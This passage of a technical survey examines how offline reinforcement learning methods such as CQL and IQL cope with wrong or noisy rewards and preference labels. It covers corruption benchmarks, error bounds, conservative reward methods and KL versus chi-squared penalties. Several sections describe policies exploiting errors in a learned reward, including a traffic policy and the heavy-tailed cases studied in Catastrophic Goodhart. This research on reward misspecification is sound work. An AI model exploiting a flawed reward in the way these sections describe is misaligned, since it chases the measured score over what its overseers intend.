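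On the medium-expert HalfCheetah log, CQL scored 81.2 with every reward set to zero in the experiments of Li and colleagues, compared with earlier scores of 59.5 with a conventional learned reward and 94.9 with the diffusion model of Pang and colleagues. The implementations and tuning differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the diffusion model added about 14 points and that the conventional reward was worse than none. A low score is also hard to interpret, because CQL can fail even with a correct reward if the log lacks its terminal steps.

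Some later work has changed its benchmarks in response. For *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new logs from Meta-World and another simulator and checked them with zero, random and negated rewards. On many of the new tasks, existing methods failed to learn properly even with a large number of preference labels.

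D4RL is still used to test learned rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested several ways of choosing comparisons and fitting reward models. Across 12 D4RL tasks, models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies with similar scores. Policy scores on such logs therefore cannot rank the reward models. Accuracy on unseen comparisons measures the models more directly, although it can miss the errors on individual steps described earlier.

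## What happens when some of the rewards or preferences are wrong

In practice, many reward errors affect only part of a log. An annotator sometimes picks the wrong segment, or a sensor fails for a while, but the other labels are correct. CQL's performance with such errors varies widely. With the same share of wrong rewards, it can perform well on one simulated robot and fail completely on another.

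### Wrong rewards on 30% of steps

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, tested CQL and six other methods on D4RL's medium-replay logs for three robots. They altered a random 30% of the steps. In one test they replaced those steps' rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, a range they chose because smaller random errors did little harm. In another they reversed the sign of the rewards. They trained each method four times and ran the resulting policies in the unaltered simulator.

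The next table includes IQL and EDAC. EDAC is a conservative method that trains many Q-functions and lowers the value of actions they disagree on. The figures after ± are the spread over the four runs.

| Robot | Altered rewards | CQL | IQL | EDAC | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 32.6 ± 19.6 | 42.3 ± 0.4 | 38.6 ± 0.3 | 35.8 ± 0.9 |
| Walking | Random | 69.4 ± 7.4 | 65.3 ± 8.4 | 4.3 ± 3.6 | 16.0 ± 7.4 |
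| Hopping | Random | 70.8 ± 8.9 | 69.7 ± 18.8 | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 19.5 ± 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Sign reversed | −1.7 ± 0.3 | 42.6 ± 0.4 | 40.3 ± 0.5 | 35.8 ± 0.9 |
| Walking | Sign reversed | 67.0 ± 6.1 | 73.5 ± 4.9 | 57.3 ± 33.2 | 16.0 ± 7.4 |
| Hopping | Sign reversed | 49.6 ± 12.3 | 57.3 ± 9.7 | 21.2 ± 1.9 | 19.5 ± 3.4 |

With random rewards, CQL and IQL did about equally well on the walking and hopping robots. EDAC, which is also conservative about actions, nearly always failed, so this kind of conservatism does not guarantee robustness to wrong rewards. On HalfCheetah, CQL's spread of 19.6 is about what three successful runs near 44 and one complete failure would produce. When the signs of the rewards were reversed, CQL's small spread suggests that all four runs failed.

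Yang and colleagues also altered the states, actions and next states, one at a time. Averaged over all four kinds of random corruption, CQL scored 35.5. They report this as a loss of 42.3%, which implies an average of about 62 with clean data. The next table shows the scores for each kind of corruption, averaged over the three robots. In the adversarial tests, they used a search procedure to find the changes to states, actions and next states that most reduced the values estimated by an EDAC agent. For rewards, the adversarial change was the sign reversal.

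| Altered part of the record | CQL, random | CQL, adversarial | IQL, random | IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 23.7 | 48.3 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Action | 50.8 | 19.0 | 63.3 | 31.0 |
| Reward | 57.6 | 38.3 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Next state | 9.9 | 1.0 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| Average | 35.5 | 26.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |

Random rewards alone reduced CQL's average from about 62 to 57.6, a loss of 6%. Most of the 42.3% loss came from altered states and next states. When a next state is wrong, the Bellman target uses a Q-value from a state that did not follow and may be unlike any in the log. CQL's penalty does not act in such states, which may explain why corrupting next states did the most damage.

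CQL's score with clean rewards is uncertain. Two of the earlier benchmark comparisons put it at about 72 on the same three logs, which would make the loss from random rewards 20%. Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 66.8% in the adversarial tests, but CQL's score of 26.6 in those tests is only 57% below a clean score of 62. For the other methods, the clean scores calculated from the random and adversarial losses are nearly the same, so one of CQL's two percentages is probably a mistake.

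The noise had less effect when the logged behaviour was better. On the medium-expert logs with 30% random rewards, CQL scored 87.3 on HalfCheetah, 104.2 on the walking robot and 90.8 on the hopping robot. The average of 94.1 is close to the 96 to 102 that other papers report with clean data.

### Errors that average out

Reversing the sign on a random 30% of steps does not make bad actions look better than good ones on average. If the true reward for some state and action is r, the average logged reward becomes

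0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r

Reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards shrinks the average reward from r to 0.4r, and replacing 30% with random numbers that average zero shrinks it to 0.7r. In both cases the actions keep their ranking, and the smaller rewards have the same effect as raising α, the weight on CQL's conservative penalty, by a factor of 2.5 for the sign reversals and 1.4 for the random numbers. The tabular theory therefore predicts a policy closer to the logged behaviour, plus some sampling error.

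The sampling error can be large. HalfCheetah policies earned about 4 points per step in the earlier tests with constant rewards. For a true reward of 4, the random replacements give an average of 2.8 with a standard deviation of 9.7, and the sign reversals give an average of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 3.7. Because states and actions in these tasks are continuous, the same pair rarely occurs twice, so the network has to average over similar steps.

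CQL still scored well above plain imitation on the walking and hopping robots, which fits this prediction. When Yang and colleagues multiplied the chosen rewards by −2 instead of −1, the average reward fell to 0.1r, which is equivalent to raising α tenfold. CQL's score dropped to 28.4 on the walking robot and 22.9 on the hopping robot, not far above plain imitation. However, the noise also grew relative to the remaining reward, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether extra conservatism or sampling error caused the drop.

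A heavier penalty should move CQL towards plain imitation, which scores 35.8 on HalfCheetah, so it does not explain CQL's collapse to −1.7 there. CQL also scored between −2.3 and 5.0 on this robot under the three other adversarial corruptions, so unstable training is a more likely cause than anything specific to rewards. When Li and colleagues negated every reward in this robot's medium-replay log, CQL still scored 32.4, but with α = 100, which they had selected using the true reward. Yang and colleagues did not test different values of α, so we cannot tell from their results whether a heavier penalty would have prevented the collapse.

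Independent errors are also more harmful when the true reward is sparse. In four AntMaze tasks, where the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, Yang and colleagues replaced 20% of the rewards with large random numbers. CQL scored zero in all four, and IQL scored between 0.6 and 12.4. If the random numbers again range from −30 to 30, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7.7 per step, and reducing it to 0.1 would require averaging about 6,000 similar records. CQL scored 15.0 or less in the same mazes with noisy actions and correct rewards, so the corrupted rewards may not be the only cause of the zeros.

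### Why weighted imitation is sturdier

Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness to the way it trains its policy. IQL estimates the value of a state, V(s), from the Q-values of logged actions, giving more weight to the higher ones. The policy then copies each logged action with weight

exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where β is 3 in their experiments. Wrong rewards can still distort these weights. If an error raises an action's advantage Q − V from −0.5 to +0.5, its weight rises from 0.22 to 4.5. But the policy still trains only on actions that someone took. CQL's actor moves towards whatever action the critic values most, and a distorted critic can lead it away from all of them.

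They tested this explanation on the hopping and walking robots by corrupting all four parts of the record, each at 10%. Removing IQL's special way of estimating V lowered the score. Keeping it but training the policy to directly maximise Q reduced the score almost to zero, below that of plain imitation. These results support their explanation for mixed corruption, but they are weaker evidence about reward errors alone, since CQL matched IQL under random rewards on two of the three robots.

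Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the return that IQL loses to corruption. Apart from ordinary imitation error, the loss is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(M · ζ/N)

Here M measures coverage and is at least 1, N is the number of records, and ζ is the total corruption. If only rewards are wrong, ζ/N is twice the average size of the error per step. The bound shrinks as the average error shrinks, but adding data with the same average error does not reduce it.

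The bound is too loose to be useful at the level of corruption in the experiments. If R_max is 1 and 30% of the rewards are wrong by 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 15,500, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200. The proof also assumes that the learner already has the correct optimal value function, so it mainly covers the effect of corruption on the final imitation step. CQL has no matching result, so the theorem does not show that IQL is more robust than CQL.

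### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues modify IQL in three ways to make **Robust IQL**. The first rescales every component of the state to a common range. The second replaces the squared Bellman error with the Huber loss, which for an error x is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, an error of 30 moves the estimate no more than an error of 1 does, whereas under a squared loss it would move it 30 times as much. This shifts the estimate from the mean of the targets towards their median. If 70% of similar steps have the correct reward r and 30% have −r, the mean is 0.4r but the median is r. The median is also wrong if more than half the rewards are wrong in the same way.

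The third change trains several Q-functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates. With five Q-functions and the 0.25 quantile, the program uses the second-lowest estimate. The Q-functions disagree more on corrupted records, so these records receive lower values and less weight in the imitation step. Unlike CQL's penalty, this penalty targets records that look unreliable, even when their actions are common.

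With random rewards, Robust IQL scored 43.6 on HalfCheetah, 83.2 on the walking robot and 84.8 on the hopping robot. With the signs of the rewards reversed, it scored 44.1, 85.0 and 65.8. Removing one component at a time showed that the Huber loss helped most against wrong rewards and next states, and the quantile helped most against wrong states and actions. Yang and colleagues chose the number of Q-functions, the quantile and δ separately for each robot and type of corruption, so part of the advantage may come from tuning that a user could not repeat without knowing what errors the data contained.

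Adding the Huber loss to CQL would not be straightforward. When the values are stored in a table, the squared error can balance CQL's penalty because its gradient grows with the error, but the gradient of the Huber loss never exceeds 1 in size. If μ stays fixed and α · (μ/π_β − 1) exceeds 1, as it did for the rare action in the three-action example, the value would fall without limit.

### Reward models trained on few labels

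In the corruption benchmark, the error in each wrong reward is independent of the others. A reward model trained on preferences can repeat the same error across thousands of steps, and training it on fewer labels is one way to make it less accurate. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,000 labels with 100, using CQL and IQL. The labels came from human annotators for the locomotion tasks and from the true reward for the robotic-hand tasks.

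LEASE also creates extra comparisons. It learns a model of the environment, generates new segments with it, and uses three reward models to predict which segment in each pair is better. It keeps a pair only if the average prediction is confident and the three predictions are close. The next table gives average scores over six logs of each type.

| Tasks and learner | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and generated pairs | 20 labels and generated pairs |
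|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 | not listed |
| Robotic hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 | not listed |
| Robotic hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 68.6 |

Reducing the labels by 95% lowered CQL's locomotion score by only about five points and IQL's by almost 13. This could mean that CQL is less sensitive to errors in the reward, or that it was already making little use of the reward. On the medium HalfCheetah log, CQL scored 43.4 with 2,000 labels and 43.5 with 100. Li and colleagues obtained 43.2 on that log with every reward set to zero. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah log, where the reward has to separate two kinds of behaviour, CQL's score fell from 62.7 to 48.3 with fewer labels, and the generated pairs raised it only to 53.2. The comparison does not include the true reward, and α was 5 throughout.

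Liu and colleagues found that selecting pairs raised the accuracy of the generated labels from 85.4% to 87.4% on three expert robotic-hand logs. On locomotion tasks, selection raised CQL's score by a few points, for example from 49.9 to 53.2 on the medium-expert HalfCheetah log. Because accuracy and score were measured on different tasks, these results do not show how much a given gain in accuracy improves a policy.

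Liu and colleagues also derive a bound in which the loss due to reward error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of labels. The bound includes a factor C, the average reward error under the learned policy divided by the average under the logged behaviour. Positive and negative errors can cancel in these averages. If two equally common logged actions have errors of +0.05 and −0.05, the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite, although the errors are small. The bound also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward closely, which excludes some of the most persistent systematic errors.

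### Noisy preferences and the accuracy of the reward model

In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use no reward model. They give every step of a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected segment −1, then run an ordinary offline algorithm. Their simulated annotator chose between segments at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it made more mistakes on close comparisons.

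The next table averages their scores over three robots.

| Log | True reward | Binary labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 78.7 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| Medium-replay | 77.4 | 41.7 | 31.7 |
| Medium-expert | 98.9 | 99.9 | 84.2 |

Training with binary labels scored as well as training with the true reward on the medium-expert logs, but scored almost half as much lower on the medium-replay logs. A medium-expert log contains two distinct levels of skill, and a crude label may be enough to distinguish them. Xu and colleagues used four offline algorithms, including CQL, but do not say which one produced each score in this comparison. They name CQL only in a separate test on the medium-expert HalfCheetah log, where binary labels worked better with it than with other learners. They did not vary the rate of wrong labels.

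Choi and colleagues compared different rewards, but only with IQL. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list by comparing each new segment with segments already there, which yields many more pairs than the annotator compared. Across eight robot-arm tasks, IQL averaged 86.1% success with the true reward. With rewards learned from 500 comparisons, it averaged 74.8% using LiRE and 40.4% using a standard reward model. With 1,000 comparisons, those averages rose to 82.9% and 43.8%. IQL succeeded in only 10.3% of trials when all rewards were zero, so the logs are a demanding test of the reward.

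In tests on two tasks with between 0% and 30% of the labels reversed, LiRE's performance fell less than that of a reward model trained on independent pairs. In the lever-pulling task, LiRE did better with 30% of labels reversed than the other model did with none reversed (70.2%). Each segment in a ranked list takes part in several comparisons, which may limit the influence of a single wrong label.

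Choi and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards of whole segments. They tried two formulas for turning rewards into preference probabilities. The exponential one is the Bradley-Terry model, and the linear one sets the probability of preferring A to R̂(A)/(R̂(A) + R̂(B)), with all rewards positive. The correlations in the next table are for segments used to train the reward model.

| Reward model | Closing a box: correlation | Success (%) | Pressing a button: correlation | Success (%) |
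|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential | 0.76 | 10.3 | 0.87 | 9.6 |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 0.85 | 22.7 | 0.95 | 12.9 |
| Independent pairs, linear | 0.74 | 11.3 | 0.61 | 36.9 |
| Ranked lists, linear | 0.96 | 51.5 | 0.75 | 67.2 |

In the box task, the most accurate reward model led to the best policy. But in the button task, the model with a correlation of 0.95 led to 12.9% success, while the one with 0.75 led to 67.2%. The linear formula exaggerates differences between good segments, which can lower the correlation but makes the best behaviour stand out. So a single measure of accuracy over the log does not predict how well IQL will do. There is no corresponding measurement for CQL.

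### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies α and reward accuracy together, so they do not test the prediction that a heavier penalty limits the harm from a misleading reward. They also do not separate independent errors from systematic ones. Training on fewer labels increases both the random error in the reward model and the number of steps that share each mistake. Reversed labels have a similar effect because the reward model spreads each mistake to steps that no annotator saw.

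Only independent errors should matter less as the log grows, so the amount of data could help distinguish the two kinds of error. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for algorithms other than Conservative Q-Learning when an adversary can rewrite a fraction ε of the logged trajectories. Part of their bound does not shrink with more data. That part grows with √ε, so cutting the corrupted share from 20% to 5% halves it.

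A direct test would run CQL on a log where setting every reward to zero gives poor results, such as one of Choi and colleagues' logs. It would compare two errors of equal average size: independent noise in every reward, and a fault shared by similar steps, such as one from a reward model that cannot observe whether the robot is gripping the object. Each error would be tested with several values of α and several log sizes, with the true reward as a baseline. If the tabular theory holds, a larger log should repair the damage from the noise but not from the shared fault, and a larger α should bring the policy closer to the logged behaviour in both cases. If CQL instead collapsed under independent noise at every log size, as it did on HalfCheetah with reversed signs, the cause would more likely be network training than the reward error itself.

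## Methods that are cautious about the reward as well as the action

CQL's penalty depends on how often an action appears in the log, so it cannot detect a wrong reward on a common action. A learner can also be cautious about the reward. It considers every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well, not just the best fit, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

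### Planning for the least favourable reward

Suppose three candidate reward functions could explain the same preference labels. A higher log-likelihood means a candidate predicts the labels better. The last two columns show how much two policies gain over the logged behaviour under each candidate.

| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Gain of policy 1 | Gain of policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | −50.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
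| R₂ | −51.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| R₃ | −58.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

An ordinary learner uses R₁ and chooses policy 1. A cautious learner that accepts any candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the best must also consider R₂. In the worst case, policy 1 then loses 0.6 and policy 2 gains 0.2, so the learner chooses policy 2. With a tolerance of 10, it would also have to consider R₃, and would keep the logged behaviour.

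Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Let G be the class of candidate reward functions, L(r) the log-likelihood of r, and r̂ the candidate with the best fit. The confidence set is

R(D) = {r in G : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ}

and the algorithm returns the policy that maximises

min over r in R(D) of [J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r)]

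where J(π, r) is the expected return of π under r. It subtracts the return of a reference policy, usually the logged behaviour, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of a target policy by at most a constant times

C · κ · √(log(|G|/δ)/N)

where N is the number of comparisons and |G| measures the size of the class. The true reward must belong to G.

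The coefficient C expresses the coverage condition. It is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of the error in the estimated gap between the target and reference policies divided by the root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. If some candidate predicts every labelled comparison correctly but gets that gap wrong, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. If the target is the reference policy, C is zero, so the learned policy does at least as well as the reference.

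The factor κ depends on how much information a label carries. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max), where r_max is the highest possible reward for a whole trajectory. κ is therefore 5.1 for r_max = 1 and 150 for r_max = 5. The number of labels needed grows with κ². When one trajectory is far better, annotators almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

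A log can cover a good policy's individual steps well but its whole trajectories poorly. The policy might take each logged action only twice as often as the log does, yet produce a particular 20-step trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. Zhan and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can learn a good policy from trajectory comparisons with step coverage alone, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards.

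If the environment is also unknown, a second confidence set covers its transition probabilities, and the policy has to do well under the worst combination of reward and transition probabilities from the two sets. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same pair of sets. The bound in *OPRIDE* (2026) has one part that shrinks with the size of the log and another that shrinks with the number of preference queries, so adding unlabelled records doesn't change the second part.

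### A formula for linear rewards

The minimum over a confidence set is hard to compute in general. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, solve it exactly for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If x is the average feature vector under a policy minus a reference vector, the policy's cautious value is

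θ̂ · x − b · √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here θ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, where z is the difference between the two items' features. The radius b shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The second term is large if the policy relies on features that rarely differ between the two items in a labelled pair.

The formula is simplest when a single decision has a separate reward for each action. Suppose annotators compared ventilator setting A with B 400 times and B with C only 4 times. Relative to A, the subtraction is k · √(1/400) for B and k · √(1/400 + 1/4) for C, because the only evidence about C passes through B. With k = 1, the results are:

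| Setting | Estimated advantage over A | Subtraction | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The cautious learner chooses B. Without the subtraction, it would choose C based on only four comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which the ordinary learner loses at least 0.1 on average no matter how many comparisons it has, while the cautious learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

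The formula may not be usable for neural networks, so they list CQL as one of several heuristic substitutes. This is reasonable if annotators compared actions about as often as those actions appear in the log. But if setting C appeared in the log 10,000 times, the formula would still subtract 0.50, while CQL might subtract almost nothing.

### Model-based Conservative Planning

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the confidence set with a penalty that a program can compute. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), solves

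max over π, min over r and P: J(π, r, P) − J(π_ref, r) + λ₁ · E₁(r) + λ₂ · E₂(P)

where P is a model of the environment. E₁ is the average difference between r and the best-fitting reward in how far apart they place the two segments of a labelled pair. E₂ compares P with the best-fitting environment model on the logged steps. Training alternates between finding the worst r and P for the current policy and improving the policy against them. A smaller λ is more cautious, because it lets the worst case move further from the best fit.

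To see which rewards the minimisation lowers, suppose for simplicity that each trajectory has its own reward in a table. A trajectory with frequency m in the log and q under the policy appears in a fraction of about 2m of the labelled pairs. Lowering its reward by x changes the objective by −(q − m)x + 2λ₁mx. The minimisation therefore lowers the trajectory's reward if the policy produces it more than about 1 + 2λ₁ times as often as it appears in the log.

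After T rounds of training, MCP's shortfall from a target policy is at most a constant times

R_max · √(log|A|/T) + κ · R_max · C_R · √(log|R|/N) + R_max · (C_P + M_P) · H · √(log|P|/N)

R_max is the highest possible trajectory reward, |A| the number of actions and H the number of steps. |R| and |P| measure the sizes of the reward and environment classes, and the last two terms also grow slowly as the permitted chance of failure shrinks. C_R and C_P measure how well the data cover the target policy, and M_P measures how well the data cover the intermediate policies produced during training. Wang and Zhou present the result as needing coverage of the target policy alone, but M_P can make the bound useless if the data cover those intermediate policies poorly.

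MCP was tested on eight robot-arm tasks. The next table gives success rates in percent with 1,000 comparisons. APPO, another conservative method, learns an additional value function.

| Task | Ordinary reward model | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Pressing a button, with a wall | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Turning a dial | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 |
| Sweeping | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
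| Closing a box | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| Average rank among six methods | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.13 |

MCP has the best average rank, but APPO has a higher average success rate. With 500 comparisons, MCP averages 48.7%, slightly below the ordinary reward model's 49.2%. The average with the true reward is the same as in Choi and colleagues' experiments, so the logs are probably the same too. Their method, LiRE, did much better than MCP with the same numbers of comparisons, so getting more information from the annotators seems to have helped more than planning for the worst reward.

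When Wang and Zhou reversed labels at random, MCP's success rate on the drawer task fell more slowly than the ordinary reward model's.

### Penalising disagreement among reward models

An approximation that takes less compute is to train several reward models from different starting weights and subtract a multiple of their standard deviation from their average prediction. If three models predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for one step and 0.2, 1.4 and 2.0 for another, the averages are 1.0 and 1.2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.92 and 0.45, so the first step now ranks higher. This can catch errors caused by having few labels, because models trained on the same labels may extrapolate differently.

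Rewards learned from preferences have no fixed offset or scale, which complicates the calculation. Two models that differ only by a constant of 5 rank all equal-length segments the same way, yet their predictions have a standard deviation of 2.5 at every step. If one model's rewards are twice the other's, the penalty is largest wherever the rewards are largest. The developer therefore has to put the models on a common offset and scale before calculating the penalty.

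Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, object that nobody has properly explained why disagreement should track uncertainty in human preferences. They instead estimate a Beta distribution for each trajectory's chance of beating an average one, with two parameters that act as counts of wins and losses. Three wins and one loss give a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.19, while 300 wins and 100 losses give the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.02. The policy then maximises its average return over the worst outcomes. They report that their method outperformed others in mazes and robot control, especially in the worst cases.

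The evidence for ensembles is modest. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected scores from different papers in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. On nine locomotion logs with human labels, IQL averaged 71.7 with an ensemble of reward models and 73.3 with an ordinary learned reward. These scores do not isolate the effect of subtracting disagreement.

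### Lowering the reward of random actions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, put the caution into the reward model's training. Their method, whose name stands for Conservative Reward for model-based Offline Policy optimization, minimises

E[(r̂(s, a) − R(s, a))²] + β · E[r̂(s, ā)]

where R is the logged reward and ā is an action drawn uniformly at random. For a table of rewards, the solution is

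r̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − (β/2) · u/π_β(a|s)

where u is the probability of each action under uniform choice. (The published formula omits the factor of ½, which only changes the meaning of β.) The program then trains an ordinary actor-critic method on the log and on steps simulated with a learned model of the environment.

When μ is uniform, CQL's adjustment, −α · (μ/π_β − 1), has the same form as CROP's reduction of the reward, apart from a constant. CROP is therefore cautious about rare actions, even though it acts on the reward. It can prevent a reward model from overrating an unlogged action in a simulated step, but it hardly changes the reward of a common action, even if the logged reward is wrong. The reduction has no limit for unlogged actions, so the program restricts predicted rewards to the range in the log.

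CROP averaged 78.6 on 12 locomotion logs, compared with 68.9 for COMBO, an extension of CQL that learns an environment model. These tests used the true rewards, so they measure only protection against unfamiliar actions.

### Keeping to the returns of whole trajectories

Reward errors on logged steps can still mislead a learner that combines pieces of different trajectories. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a log that includes the routes s₁–s₃–s₅, s₁–s₄–s₆ and s₂–s₄–s₅. From s₁, the best route is s₁–s₃–s₅. The reward model gives the step from s₄ to s₅ a reward of 3 instead of the correct 2. A learner that uses a Q-function joins s₁–s₄ from one route to s₄–s₅ from another, because the combined route has the highest learned return. Every step of that route is in the log, so a penalty on unlogged actions would not prevent the mistake.

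In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR) trains a Decision Transformer, a network that imitates logged actions given the return that followed them. Since no logged route from s₁ contains the overrated step, the network favours s₃. DTR adds a second training term that favours actions with high Q-values, so that the policy can still combine good parts of different logged routes. The term's weight starts at zero and grows during training. The code also divides the term by the average size of the Q-values, which removes much of its dependence on the scale of the learned reward.

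DTR can guard against a reward overestimate that matters only when the learner joins parts of different trajectories. But if the reward model overrates an entire logged trajectory, the network imitates that trajectory. With human labels, DTR averaged 82.9 on the nine locomotion logs, compared with 67.5 for the Decision Transformer alone.

Part of DTR's gain comes from normalising each of several reward models before averaging them. Without this step, the average score fell to 80.3. DTR's theoretical bound is for an algorithm that also minimises over a confidence set of rewards, which the implementation does not do.

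### Limiting the reward model's confidence

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, address the tendency of learned rewards to grow without limit when the labels are consistent. They soften each label, so that the chosen segment counts as preferred with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. The best-fitting difference in reward is then

log((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. STAR combines this with a conservative Q-function whose targets use only actions in the data, and keeps the policy close to the one this Q-function implies.

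The softer labels limit how strongly a few comparisons can affect the policy. They cannot correct a consistent mistake, because the wrong segment still ends up with the higher reward. Removing either part of STAR lowered its performance in tests where the policy also collected new data:

| Task | STAR | Without softened labels | Without conservative Q-function | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
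| Running robot (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Opening a window (% success) | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| Sweeping (% success) | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

The offline gains are smaller. Bai and colleagues report a 29.7% improvement over earlier methods, but in their results STAR averaged 91.5 on four locomotion logs, only 3% above DTR's 88.7. On four robot-arm logs, STAR scored 77.0, below the best earlier method's 79.3.

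### Chi-squared and KL penalties under reward error

All of these methods change the reward or the way the learner uses it. A penalty on departures from the reference behaviour also limits the damage from a wrong reward, and how well it does so depends on its shape. Language-model training usually penalises KL divergence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the standard objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. Its solution is

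π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability therefore grows exponentially with its learned reward. Under CQL's chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly, as the earlier single-decision formula showed.

When the policy is close to the reference, KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so β = 1 is comparable to α = 0.5. The next table shows how far above the mean an action's learned reward must be for the policy to give that action probability 0.5, if all other actions have equal rewards.

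| Frequency under the reference | KL penalty, β = 1 | Chi-squared penalty, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 499 |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 49,999 |

Whether the weaker protection matters depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results for KL penalties in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error has light tails, meaning that errors become rare very quickly as their size grows, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty is relaxed. If the error has heavy tails, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true utility than the base model.

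For example, suppose a response has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model, but the reward model overrates it by one million. With β = 1, the KL solution multiplies its probability by exp(1,000,000) before normalising, so the policy gives this response practically every time. With α = 0.5, the chi-squared solution gives it about once in a million. This agrees with the earlier limit on the overestimate under a chi-squared penalty, Var(ε)/(4α) when the mean error is zero, which is 0.5 here because the variance is about 1. The limit would offer no protection if the error had infinite variance. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward might not be.

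*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a guarantee for chi-squared penalties in training on preferences. Let e be the root-mean-square reward error under the reference policy and D the chi-squared divergence. The average error under the new policy is then at most e · √(1 + D). With e = 0.05, this is 0.10 for D = 2.78 and 0.50 for D = 99. For any β > 0,

e · √(1 + D) ≤ β(1 + D)/2 + e²/(2β)

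so a penalty proportional to D can cancel the part of the error that grows as the policy moves away. What remains is a term proportional to e²/β and a bias that grows with β. A KL penalty cannot do this in general, because KL divergence is never larger than D and can be far smaller. The guarantee becomes stronger with more labels only if they reduce e.

### Actions chosen and states visited

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. In a task with many steps, the policy's actions also determine which states it reaches, so a penalty on action choices can miss most of the change in the policy's behavior.

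In the earlier example of an unusual state that lasts for the rest of the episode, the policy enters the state with a probability of 1% per step, compared with 0.1% for the logged behaviour. The chi-squared divergence between the action choices is only 0.08 per step, but after 100 steps the divergence between the probabilities of being in the state is 3.4. The action penalty applies only until the policy enters the state, which takes 100 steps on average, so the total penalty averages at most 8.1α.

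Laidlaw and colleagues therefore state their guarantee in terms of state-action occupancy. In their traffic simulation, the policy that exploited the wrong reward left cars standing on motorway ramps indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Maximising their lower bound means subtracting

σ · √(1 − ρ²) · √X

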